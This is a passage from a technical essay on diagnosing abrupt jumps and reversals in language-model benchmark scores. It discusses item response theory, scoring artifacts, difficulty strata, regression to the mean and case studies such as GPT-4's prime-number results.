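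Items with gradual curves can also produce a steep rise in the benchmark score if they are about equally hard. On 100 items with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0, raising ability from −0.5 to 0.5 takes the score from 38% to 62%. If the difficulties are evenly spread from −5 to 5, the same rise in ability adds only 10 points. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models whole benchmarks with a curve of the same form as the item response formula, whose slope reflects how widely the difficulty of a benchmark's tasks varies. When the tasks are about equally hard, scores can rise sharply while capability improves at its usual pace.

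### Smooth totals from sudden learning

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a sum of many steps explains one of the most regular trends in AI. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token of a text, and it falls smoothly as a power law when models get larger. They suggested that models learn discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, which they called quanta, starting with those that are useful most often. In their model, the k-th most useful quantum matters for a share of predictions proportional to k^−(α+1). If every quantum reduces the loss by the same amount wherever it matters, a model that has learned the first n still has an avoidable loss proportional to

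Σₖ₌ₙ₊₁^∞ k^−(α+1) ≈ n^−α/α

This is a power law in n. If each quantum also takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, so the avoidable loss is a power law in model size too.

They built an artificial dataset in which this happens. It has 500 subtasks, some of which appear far more often than others. In each subtask, the network has to determine whether the sum of three particular bits out of 100 is odd or even. Small neural networks learned each subtask abruptly, at a network size and amount of data that varied by subtask, while the average loss fell smoothly.

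The pattern was less clear in real text, where Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models, a family of open research models, on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but more often it fell at several sizes. They attributed this to those tokens depending on many quanta. This explanation assumes that quanta exist, and they acknowledged that their riskiest assumption was that everything a model learns is discrete. They also acknowledged that the sharp drops could be noise, because they had only one training run per size.

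If the model is right, the score on a benchmark task rises gradually when the task needs quanta, or skills, that are far apart in the order of learning. The score jumps when the task needs a single quantum, or several that AI models learn at about the same time. A jump on 40 items could then come from one new skill that all of them require.

Later work supports parts of this account. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model accurately predicts how quickly loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how quickly it falls with training steps. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power-law distribution of subtasks from a theory of the data, but in that theory networks learn the quanta gradually and in parallel.

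In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report the largest token-level test. In more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on each token and took its midpoint as the token's learning time. Using only the distribution of learning times and one average shape for the drop, they closely reproduced the rate at which the total loss fell. This is good evidence that a smooth total can hide localised changes, but weaker evidence that each token has only one change, because the fitted curve allows for only one. They also averaged over groups of tokens before comparing the shapes of the drops, which would hide differences between tokens in the same group.

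In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) criticise the quantization model for treating skills as independent. They tracked nine models from four families on 91 simple tasks and recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy threshold. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, and models usually passed a task that combined two skills after the tasks that tested each skill alone. An item is therefore worth inspecting if a model solves it long before the easier items it builds on. This is only a hint, because the study followed whole tasks instead of single items, and the order was not consistent when each threshold was relative to the model's own best score.

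### Jumps from all-or-nothing scoring

The shape of an item's curve also depends on how the evaluator scores the item. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the jumps in score between smaller and larger models arise because the scoring gives no credit for a partly correct answer.

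Suppose an answer consists of L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p. If the tokens are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is p^L. For a five-token answer:

| Accuracy per token | Chance that all five are right | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.03 | 2.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

Equal improvements per token raise the score by very unequal amounts. Going from 0.3 to 0.5 adds 3 points, from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 14, and from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 42. The model at 0.3 has an expected score of 0.2%, so it would probably score zero on a 100-item test, and the ability would later seem to appear suddenly.

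Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo gave arithmetic problems to GPT-3 models of four sizes. On problems with four- or five-digit answers, accuracy jumped as the models got larger, but the number of wrong tokens in the same outputs fell smoothly. When they generated more test problems, they also found that the small models' accuracy was above zero.

They also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, and found that more than 92% of the jumps other researchers had identified were on two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. That percentage would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those metrics, because popular metrics will account for many jumps even if they don't cause them.

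The same arithmetic applies to long tasks for AI agents. If a task needs 20 steps in a row and the agent cannot recover from a mistake, an agent that succeeds at each step 95% of the time completes the task 36% of the time, and one that succeeds at each step 99% of the time completes it 82% of the time. That is a real improvement for someone who needs the whole task done, but the scoring makes it look more sudden than the underlying progress.

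An analyst with the full responses can rescore them with partial credit to check whether the original scoring made the jump sudden. If the partial-credit curve rises steadily through the break, the original scoring is the reason. If only a few items have long answers, the jump will be concentrated in those items, and if all of them do, it can be spread across the benchmark.

### Jumps that partial credit does not remove

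A smooth partial-credit curve doesn't explain a jump in accuracy if the partial credit correlates poorly with whether the whole answer is right. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) objects to counting token errors for this reason. On a word-unscrambling task where accuracy jumped, the token measure improved steadily at first and then levelled off.

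Some jumps remain under continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracks models' performance on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and the Chinese-language C-Eval, during training. Accuracy and the probability that the model gave to the correct option both started to rise once the training loss fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary.

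Chance in training can also explain a jump. A random seed sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data, and developers usually train only one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition from hundreds of seeds and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. The share of successful runs generally rose gradually with size, but a series with one run per size could jump wherever a failing run was followed by a successful one at the next size up. The two groups remained distinct when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous error measure.

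They found something similar on MMLU. They reset the last layers of a small Qwen model 80 times and retrained it on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored near zero because the models did not answer in the required format. At 10%, some runs still scored near zero, while others reached at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. When MMLU made up more than 20%, all the runs scored around 25% or higher.

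This is a counterexample to the working rule. A model that learns to answer in the required format can go from zero to about 25% on every question at once without knowing any more about the subjects. On an exam meant to measure knowledge, that first rise is an artifact, even though it is broad.

### Grouping items with similar curves

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, used item curves to predict a large model's benchmark scores from smaller models. Working at ByteDance, they trained eight models with 122 million to 12 billion parameters and a target model with 70 billion, all with the same architecture and mix of data. Their method works as follows:

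1. Each small model attempts every item 100 times. To reduce noise, they repeat this with the checkpoints just before and after the chosen one and average the three pass rates.
2. The pass rates, in order of model size, form a vector for each item, such as (0.00, 0.01, 0.03, 0.08, 0.15, 0.30, 0.52, 0.61). They remove items that every small model always failed.
3. A clustering algorithm groups items whose vectors are close together. Each cluster must contain at least ten items, and items that fit no cluster become outliers.
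4. They fit a curve to the average accuracy of each cluster.
5. They discard clusters whose curves are unsuitable for extrapolation, predict the target's accuracy on the others and average these predictions, weighted by cluster size.
6. A smooth curve converts this average into a prediction for the full benchmark.

The fitted curve is

y(C) = g + (1 − g) × exp(−aC^−b − c)

where C is training compute, g is the score from guessing, a and b control how accuracy rises, and c sets a ceiling. It follows from assuming that the loss on the correct answer falls as a power law, because the probability of that answer is exp(−loss). Averaging the probabilities over items gives roughly exp(−average loss) only if the items have similar losses, which is why the clustering comes first. They kept clusters with a > 1, b > 0.1 and c between 0 and 1. When guessing never works, a c of 1 means that accuracy levels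 off at 37%.

On eight benchmarks, the predictions for the 70B model were off by 1.55 percentage points on average and 2.68 at most. The best of four other methods had an average error of 3.10. The 70B predictions relied partly on the known scores of another large model, Qwen2-72B, which helped draw the conversion curve in the last step. Without those scores, their average error was 2.65.

Xu and colleagues say they kept the target's results out of the clustering, but their appendix describes vectors with nine entries when there were only eight small models. The ninth entry may be a mistake in the description. If it came from the 70B model, the test was easier than it appears.

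They excluded very different shares of items on different benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Items | Outliers (%) | In discarded clusters (%) | Kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 33.6 | 13.0 | 53.4 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 6.3 | 16.9 | 76.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 4.4 | 1.2 | 94.4 |

These exclusions make a break harder to explain. An item that every small model fails and a larger one suddenly solves is a strong candidate for the cause, but the method removes it before clustering. It also drops items with unusual curves if fewer than ten are alike, and a handful of mis-keyed or leaked questions could form such a group. On BIG-Bench Hard, scores on some of the excluded questions rose and fell as compute increased. The final conversion step assumes a stable relationship between the score on the kept items and the score on the full benchmark. That is often good enough for predicting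 a total, but it doesn't show how models performed on an excluded item.

An analyst can still use the clusters as a baseline. If the new model's accuracy on a cluster is far above the cluster's fitted curve, that cluster contributed to the break. The excluded items make up nearly half of BIG-Bench Hard, so the analyst also has to plot them separately and add up their contributions.

### Repeated attempts and the hardest items

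When the horizontal axis is the number of attempts, a few very hard items can determine the shape of the aggregate curve. If a model solves an item with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of failing all k attempts is (1 − p)^k. This chance falls exponentially, because each extra attempt multiplies it by the same factor. But on several benchmarks, researchers have found that the average failure rate falls much more slowly, as a power law, so that making ten times as many attempts always divides it by the same number. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how both can be true.

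This example has 150 problems in four groups. Each group is half the size of the one before it and ten times harder. The table shows the expected number of problems still unsolved, with totals rounded after adding.

| Problems | Success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.3 | 56.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 40 | 0.03 | 38.8 | 29.5 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
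| 20 | 0.003 | 19.9 | 19.4 | 14.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.7 | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| All 150 | | 124.7 | 61.1 | 26.4 | 8.4 | 0.5 |

At first, each tenfold increase in attempts cuts the number of unsolved items by a little more than half. As the model finishes one group of items, the next, harder group makes up most of the failures. Once no harder group is left, the number falls faster, dropping by a factor of about 17 between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts.

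The general result replaces the groups with a density f(p), which describes how common each success probability is. Suppose that f(p) is close to A × p^(b−1) when p is small, for some constants A and b. For large k, only problems with small p are still unsolved, and for those (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). So

average failure = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp ≈ A ∫ p^(b−1) e^(−kp) dp = A Γ(b) k^−b

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a constant for a given b. If every success probability from 0 to 1 is equally common, b is 1 and the average failure is exactly 1/(k + 1). Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions: a power law in the average requires this kind of tail of very hard problems. They state the result for the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is almost the same as average failure when failures are rare.

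They checked it on existing results from Pythia models on 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. As the number of attempts grew, the failure rate fell exponentially on each problem and as a power law on average. The distribution of single-attempt success rates had the predicted tail near zero. Problems in that tail are hard to measure, because a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will usually show no successes in 100. So they fitted one distribution to all the problems together, using the number of problems with no successes as evidence of how many had success rates too low to measure.

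The items behind a change in score therefore depend on the number of attempts. In the 150-problem example, the same model solves 17% of the problems with one attempt and 59% with ten, and about 54 of the 64 extra solutions come from the easiest group. Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 adds 18 solutions, about 14 of them from the group with a success rate of 0.003. If an evaluator reported one attempt for the old model and ten for the new one, the new model would solve many more items even if it were no more capable.

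## Splitting items by difficulty

A benchmark can have thousands of item curves, most of them noisy. Averaging the curves of items with similar difficulty leaves a handful of steadier ones. An analyst can then use item response theory to predict how much each group should gain from a general rise in ability, and compare this with the actual changes across a jump or reversal.

Such a group is a difficulty stratum. If stratum s holds nₛ of the N items and its average pass rate changes by Δₛ, then

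aggregate change = Σₛ (nₛ/N) × Δₛ

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, express the difference between two models' scores in much the same way, and note that a benchmark can miss progress at a difficulty where it has no items. They estimated the difficulty of the items in 25 benchmarks and rescaled each benchmark's difficulty range from 0 to 1. Eight benchmarks had a single gap between items that covered at least a tenth of the range. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems, the largest gap was 0.165. They also proved that an improvement confined to a stretch of difficulty no wider than the largest gap can go undetected, however often an evaluator repeats the items. A score could therefore stall while models improve within a gap, then jump when they reach the items on the other side.

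### Where difficulty ratings come from

The easiest difficulty rating to obtain is the share of attempts that earlier models failed. Sun and colleagues argue against it because it ignores how capable those models were. They prefer the difficulty estimated by a Rasch model, which accounts for ability. For most benchmarks, they used 12 models with between 1.7 billion and 397 billion parameters and ran each up to 32 times per item.

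When every model has attempted every item equally often, a plain Rasch model ranks items in the same order as their failure rates, because an item's estimated difficulty depends only on its total number of correct answers. Fitting the model changes the distances between items, but not which items are in the hardest tenth. Fitting makes a bigger difference when different models attempted different items, because an item that only strong models attempted would look too easy if judged by failure rate alone.

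Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, fitted Rasch models to the results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six datasets, then divided each dataset into ten equal groups by difficulty. As a check, they tested Qwen3 models, whose results had not been used to rate the items. Accuracy fell consistently from the easier groups to the harder ones.

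Human labels rank the items very differently from fitted difficulty. Kordi and colleagues compared fitted difficulty with school grade, expert ratings, question length and other measures. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders match and around 0 when they are unrelated. The highest value was 0.56, for answer length on MATH. The correlation for number of reasoning steps was 0.49 on GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, but −0.08 on MATH. On ARC, which contains school science questions, expert ratings correlated only weakly with difficulty for models. *RIDE* (2025) reports a stronger relationship in mathematics, with a rank correlation of −0.52 between a human difficulty scale and models' average accuracy.

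Human solving time is a finer measure of difficulty than a school grade or a three-point rating. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, used it for 50 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. They averaged the five fastest recorded times for each problem, because the site's clock starts when a problem is published and slower solvers may have started later. They sorted the problems by human time into six equal groups. For most models, success fell roughly exponentially as human time increased. With so few problems, the result depends on the number of groups. GPT-5.4's fitted success rate dropped to 50% at a human time of 3.76 hours with five groups and 5.01 hours with eight.

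A language model's guess at an item's difficulty is a poor substitute for human data. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) finds that when models estimate how hard exam questions are for students, their estimates agree more with each other than with the actual difficulty.

Explaining a break depends on how hard the items are for models, so failure rates or fitted difficulties are usually better than human ratings. However, chance in the models' results cannot affect human ratings.

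### What a common shift looks like

Suppose the new model's ability is higher by 1 and nothing else has changed. The item response formula then gives the following gains, first for items with a discrimination of 1 and, in the last column, for items with a discrimination of 2:

| Stratum | Old pass rate | New pass rate | Gain (points) | Gain if discrimination is 2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 0.05 | 0.13 | +8 | +23 |
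| Hard | 0.27 | 0.50 | +23 | +46 |
| Middle | 0.50 | 0.73 | +23 | +38 |
| Easy | 0.73 | 0.88 | +15 | +22 |
| Easiest | 0.95 | 0.98 | +3 | +4 |

Unequal gains alone are therefore not evidence of an artifact. If the five strata are equal in size and the discrimination is 1, the aggregate score rises by about 14 points, and almost two-thirds of that rise comes from the hard and middle strata. Items that start with a pass rate of about 0.38 gain the most.

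*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) notes that tasks with pass rates near 50% carry the most information about ability, so evaluators who shorten a benchmark to save money often keep these tasks. The same rise in ability will then produce a bigger score jump on the shortened benchmark than on the full version.

Strata are easier to compare using the odds of success, p/(1 − p). With a discrimination of 1, a rise of 1 in ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7 on every item. An analyst can calculate the odds from each stratum's average pass rate before and after the break, and check whether they grew by a similar factor. If the hardest stratum went from 0.05 to 0.25 and the middle one from 0.50 to 0.52, the factors would be 6.3 and 1.1. A common shift could not explain both unless the hardest items had a far higher discrimination, which the formal tests for item drift can examine.

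Odds can also show progress that is hard to see in pass rates. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) reports results on two HumanEval problems across six model sizes. Between the models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, the pass rate rose from 0.36 to 0.80 on the easy problem and from 0.0006 to 0.008 on the hard one. The hard problem gained less than one percentage point, but its odds grew 13-fold, compared with sevenfold for the easy problem. The 13-fold figure is uncertain because the 0.0006 pass rate probably comes from a single success in 1,600 attempts.

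### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

Under a common shift, every stratum improves. Tung-Yu Wu and Melody Lo, in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling*, found a case in which some strata got worse while others got better. They tested 56 models on MMLU's 14,042 questions. Accuracy stayed almost flat up to a certain amount of training compute and then climbed steeply.

Accuracy doesn't register small changes in a model's confidence, so they used a continuous score. They rescaled the model's probabilities for the answer options so that they added up to 1, and called the correct option's share q. The score for a question is −(1 − q)², which they named the target-conditioned Brier score. A model that is certain of the right answer scores 0, one that rules it out scores −1, and one that divides its probability evenly among four options scores −0.56.

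The threshold was set where accuracy jumped, at about 3 × 10²² operations for MMLU. Each question was rated by its average score across all the models below the threshold, and the questions were sorted by that rating into ten equal groups.

On the easiest questions, scores rose, then fell, then rose again from around the threshold. On the hardest questions, they fell at first and rose later. The two trends roughly cancelled below the threshold, so the average hardly moved. Above it, both groups improved and the average rose sharply. Wu and Lo found similar patterns, some mild, on five BIG-Bench tasks known for sudden jumps, but not on three tasks where performance improves steadily with compute.

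Some of this cancelling is unavoidable, because when the average over all questions is flat, a rise in one group has to come with a fall in another, however the analyst groups the questions. The order in which scores on the easy and hard questions rose and fell is more informative, as is the upturn in scores on the easy ones near the threshold.

For the easy questions, Wu and Lo suggest an explanation based on deep double descent, a pattern in which larger networks first do worse because they fit noise in their training data, then improve again at still larger sizes. For the hard questions, they suggest that partly capable models perform an easier "distractor task" that leads them to a wrong answer. One of the hardest questions asks where heat doesn't flow from, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The correct option is "cold to hot without external energy". Models below the threshold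 gave it an average probability of 0.18, which is worse than guessing. They gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be correct if the question didn't include the word "doesn't".

The example only partly fits Wu and Lo's conclusion that small models overlook the negation. The models also gave 0.29 to "cold to hot ever", and overlooking the negation would not lead a model to prefer that option.

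The pattern also depends on how answers are scored. With accuracy instead, the easiest group still rose, fell and rose again, but the hardest group dropped to near zero and stayed there. With the Brier score computed without rescaling the probabilities, the declines disappeared on two of the BIG-Bench tasks, arithmetic and Persian-QA.

Chance variation between training runs could also produce a U-shaped average. Zhao and colleagues trained many small models on a counting task, and average accuracy first fell and then rose as the networks got wider. But among the runs that reached at least 50% accuracy, performance kept improving with width. The average dipped because fewer runs succeeded at intermediate widths. Wu and Lo had only one trained copy of each model, so they could not rule this out.

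### A forecast from the easiest and hardest groups

Wu and Lo used these trends to forecast the jump from the models below the threshold. Their method, Slice-and-Sandwich, has four steps:

1. Sort the questions into three groups by difficulty and set the middle group aside.
2. Fit a polynomial in the logarithm of compute to each remaining group's Brier score, of degree 5 for the easy group and degree 2 for the hard group.
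3. Extend both curves past the threshold and average them.
4. Convert the result to accuracy with a straight line fitted to the small models, then add a constant so that the average prediction for those models is correct.

They compared it with an S-shaped curve fitted directly to accuracy. On MMLU, only their method predicted the steep rise. On arithmetic, the S-shaped curve gave a reasonable forecast but missed the acceleration, which their method captured.

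This success depends on settings they chose by hand. They set a separate threshold for each dataset after seeing where accuracy jumped, so the forecast always began just where the jump did. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that this reliance on hindsight may limit the method's value on new tasks. They also picked the polynomial degrees to suit the shapes they saw. The forecasts were poor with degree 7 for the easy group, or with degree 4 or 6 for the hard group. The results changed little with five or seven groups, and lower thresholds mostly worked as well, with an exception on MMLU.

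Using polynomials also biases the forecast towards a jump. A quadratic fitted to scores that fall and then level off must soon turn upwards, whether or not larger models improve. A harder test would apply the same settings to tasks on which larger models' scores stayed flat, and count how often the method wrongly forecast a rise.

### Regression to the mean

Items that look unusually hard on one set of attempts tend to look easier on the next, even if the model has not changed. This is regression to the mean. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* attributes it to random measurement error combined with extreme first scores, and warns that without a comparison group, people easily mistake it for the effect of a treatment.

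Suppose a model has a true pass rate of 0.5 on each of 1,000 items and makes ten attempts at each. By chance, it will get three or fewer right on about 172 items, and the average measured pass rate on those will be 0.26. An analyst who labels these items as hard and runs the same model again will find an average of about 0.50, a rise of 24 points without any improvement in the model. The average on the roughly 172 items with seven or more correct answers will fall by the same amount.

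Cacioli's comparison of Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 has this shape. The counts below leave out items that both models always passed or always failed:

| Llama 3 pass rate | Items | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | 454 | 163 | 0 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 187 | 0 | 105 |

The results were more extreme for the Qwen pair. Of the 273 items with the lowest pass rates, 82.8% changed reliably, all for the better. Of the 218 items with the highest pass rates, 81.2% changed reliably, most for the worse.

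The zeros in the table mean little, because an item that starts at 0.1 cannot fall by two answers in ten. The exclusions also exaggerate the pattern. An item that Llama 3 always failed is in the table only if Llama 3.1 passed it at least once, so it must have moved up. Cacioli kept 382 of the 1,430 items that Llama 3 always failed or always passed. These 382 make up 60% of the 641 items in the two bins, and because of the exclusions, every one of them had to move towards the middle.

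Sampling noise also contributes, but it cannot explain the largest changes. Pass rates moved by 0.5 or more on half of the Llama items that Cacioli classed as reliably changed. If both models have a true pass rate of 0.3 on an item and the old model passed it once in ten attempts, the new model has only about a 5% chance of passing it six or more times in ten.

Most of the large changes are therefore probably real differences between the models, but real differences can also cause regression to the mean. Where one model is unusually weak, another will tend to do better, whichever of the two is newer. To check for this, an analyst can group the items by the new model's pass rate and compare the old model's pass rate in each group. If the old model did better on the new model's hardest items and worse on its easiest ones, by about as much as the scores shifted in the original grouping, then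 the original pattern is no evidence that the update favoured hard items over easy ones.

### Could regression explain the opposite trends?

Wu and Lo rated difficulty with the models below the threshold and then plotted the same models' scores. Models this small do little better than guessing on MMLU, so their probabilities depend partly on accidents, such as a preference for one option letter. A question can end up in the easiest group because these accidents favoured its correct option in many of the models. Sampling noise isn't the cause, because Wu and Lo read the probabilities directly instead of sampling answers.

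Scores on the easy group will then be highest for the models that most resemble the average of the set and lower for models that resemble it less, which could include the smallest models and those just below the threshold. In that case, the easy group's curve would rise and then fall, the hard group's would fall and then rise, and the overall average would stay flat. Wu and Lo found much the same pattern below the threshold.

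Regression to the mean is a poor explanation for the results for models above the threshold. Those models played no part in the difficulty ratings, so regression should lower their scores on easy questions and raise them on hard ones, but scores rose on both. The improvement on easy questions is therefore probably real, while regression may have exaggerated the improvement on hard ones. The opposite trends below the threshold are the most doubtful part of the result.

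Grouping questions the same way did not produce opposite trends on the three tasks without jumps, which is some evidence that the grouping alone does not create them. But performance on those tasks improves steadily with compute, so their difficulty ratings probably reflect real difficulty more than chance, which leaves less room for regression to the mean.

### Rating difficulty on separate data

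An analyst can avoid this problem by rating difficulty on one set of results and measuring the change on another. With 50 attempts per model, the analyst can rate the items on 25 of the old model's attempts and measure the change from the other 25. In the example with 1,000 items, the 172 apparently hard ones would then start at about 0.50 and stay there. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* similarly suggests that clinical trials assess patients repeatedly before treatment to establish how severe their symptoms are.

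When only one set of old results exists and it is too small to divide, *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* recommends Blomqvist's method, which corrects the apparent link between starting value and change if the size of the measurement error is known. For pass rates, the binomial formula estimates that error.

Separate attempts remove only the sampling noise. Removing the old model's peculiarities as well requires ratings from other models, as in Kordi and colleagues' check on the Qwen3 family. To test Wu and Lo's result this way, someone could divide their small models into two halves with a similar range of compute, rate the questions with one half and plot the scores of the other. Models from the same family should go into the same half, because they often share training data and so may share peculiarities. If the easy and hard groups still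 moved in opposite directions, regression would be an unlikely explanation.

### The GPT-4 forecast on HumanEval

An early forecast by difficulty group came from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Before GPT-4's training finished, the company registered predictions of its performance on HumanEval. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six buckets according to how well smaller models did on them. The predictions assumed that

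−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^−k

where C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants. OpenAI fitted this to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and extended the curve.

OpenAI published a chart only for the third-easiest bucket, where the prediction was very accurate. It describes the predictions for the other five as almost as good, except mainly for the easiest bucket, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

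OpenAI gives no reason for the miss. Regression to the mean would make GPT-4 fall short of the forecast on the easiest bucket, because some problems may have entered that bucket through lucky results from the smaller models, and a forecast fitted to the same results would be too high. It should also have made GPT-4 beat the forecast on the hardest bucket, but OpenAI does not mention this.

A single problem could also have caused the miss. Each bucket held about 25 problems, and averaging the logarithms of pass rates gives great weight to low ones. If 24 problems have a pass rate of 0.95 and one has a pass rate of 0.05, the log average corresponds to a pass rate of 0.84. OpenAI notes that performance on individual problems occasionally worsens with scale.

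The 15 omitted problems are a more serious limitation for predicting a break, because the forecast could not have shown a sudden improvement on them. The clustering method of Xu and colleagues has the same limitation.

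## Splitting items by answer, topic and scoring rule

Besides grouping items by difficulty, an analyst can group them by correct answer or topic. The formula that adds up the contributions of difficulty strata still works as long as each item belongs to exactly one group. An analyst can also score the same responses under two different rules.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime, with an instruction to think step by step before answering yes or no. They first reported that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while the older GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8% on the same questions. The revised figures for GPT-4 show a smaller fall, from 84% to 51%.

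All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always said yes would have scored 100%, and one that always said no would have scored 0%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tested the same models on 500 composite numbers, which have divisors other than 1 and themselves. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered that a number was prime, and the June version almost always answered that it was composite. GPT-3.5's default answer switched in the opposite direction.

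In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Kapoor speculates that OpenAI's later fine-tuning (further training that shapes how a model responds) used fewer primes and more composites. OpenAI declined to comment on the study.

### Rebuilding the confusion tables

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers. On the mixed set, accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1% with the step-by-step instruction and from 59.6% to 51.0% without it. These figures are enough to reconstruct most of a confusion table, which counts how often a model gave each answer for each correct answer.

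In June, with the step-by-step instruction, GPT-4 answered "composite" to almost every question. Chen and colleagues report these answers in two groups, 49.9% and 48.8% of all questions, and give the total as 99.7%, but it is 98.7%. The overall accuracy of 51.1% fits only if the first group were composites and the second were primes, which means the model got 499 composites and 12 primes right.

Twelve out of 500 is 2.4%, the same as in the first version of the study, so both versions probably used the same responses to the primes. If that is also true for March, the model got 488 primes right (97.6%), and the other 352 of its 840 correct answers were on composites.

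| Correct answer | March: "prime" | March: "composite" | June: "prime" | June: "composite" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime (500 items) | 488 | 12 | 12 | 488 |
| Composite (500 items) | 148 | 352 | 1 | 499 |

The table assumes that every wrong response gave the opposite answer, and that none was simply unreadable.

The primes contributed −47.6 points to the change in the score and the composites +14.7, for a net fall of 32.9. The original fall, measured on primes alone, was 95.2 points, so leaving out the composites accounts for 62.3 points of it, or about two-thirds.

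With harder composites, the change in which answer the model favours would explain nearly all of the change in score. Narayanan and Kapoor made composites by multiplying two primes and left out any number with a factor below 30, so a model could not spot them from the last digit. The March version got almost all of these wrong. On an equal mix of these composites and the primes, both versions would have scored near 50%. Chen and colleagues' composites included easier ones, such as 4323, which is divisible by 3 (the March version got that one wrong too). The responses are public, so anyone could next split the composites by their smallest factor.

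### The change that remained

A change in the model's default answer cannot explain the remaining fall on the mixed set, because a model that always gives the same answer scores 50% there, whichever answer it gives. In March, GPT-4 answered "prime" for 97.6% of the primes and 29.6% of the composites. In June, those rates were 2.4% and 0.2%, so it had almost stopped distinguishing primes from composites, though it had told many of them apart in March.

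Most of this loss came from a change in how the model responded to the step-by-step instruction, which added 24.4 points to its accuracy in March and 0.1 in June. On the primes, the average response shrank from 821 characters to fewer than four. Narayanan and Kapoor also found that the June version did not follow the instruction. They doubt that the March version was testing for primes, because it often listed the possible divisors and ruled them all out without dividing. Even so, writing out the steps must have helped on some of the composites.

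Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability from its behaviour in response to a particular prompt, and see no evidence that capability declined. They are right that the test does not show a decline, but it does not show that the capability remained either. Showing that would require finding a prompt with which the June version matched the March score.

Results on a second task suggest a real change in behaviour. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1, as with 7, 49, 97, 130, 10, 1. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count the happy numbers in short intervals. Accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June with the step-by-step instruction, but rose from 27.0% to 32.0% without it. The June version usually answered that there was exactly one happy number. That answer was right only about a third of the time, so no other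 fixed answer is likely to have been right often enough to produce the March score of 83.6%.

### Tests on which a shortcut is always wrong

The prime-number test contained only items on which the June version's default answer was wrong. Other researchers have built tests like this on purpose. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. They received 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11. Each task needed at least 300 items. They also tested the submissions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that entrants could not tailor a task to the quirks of one model family.

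They then paid people to answer a sample of at least 50 items from each winning task, and these answers matched the key at least 98% of the time. This check was necessary because an easy true-or-false test with a reversed answer key would almost certainly show inverse scaling.

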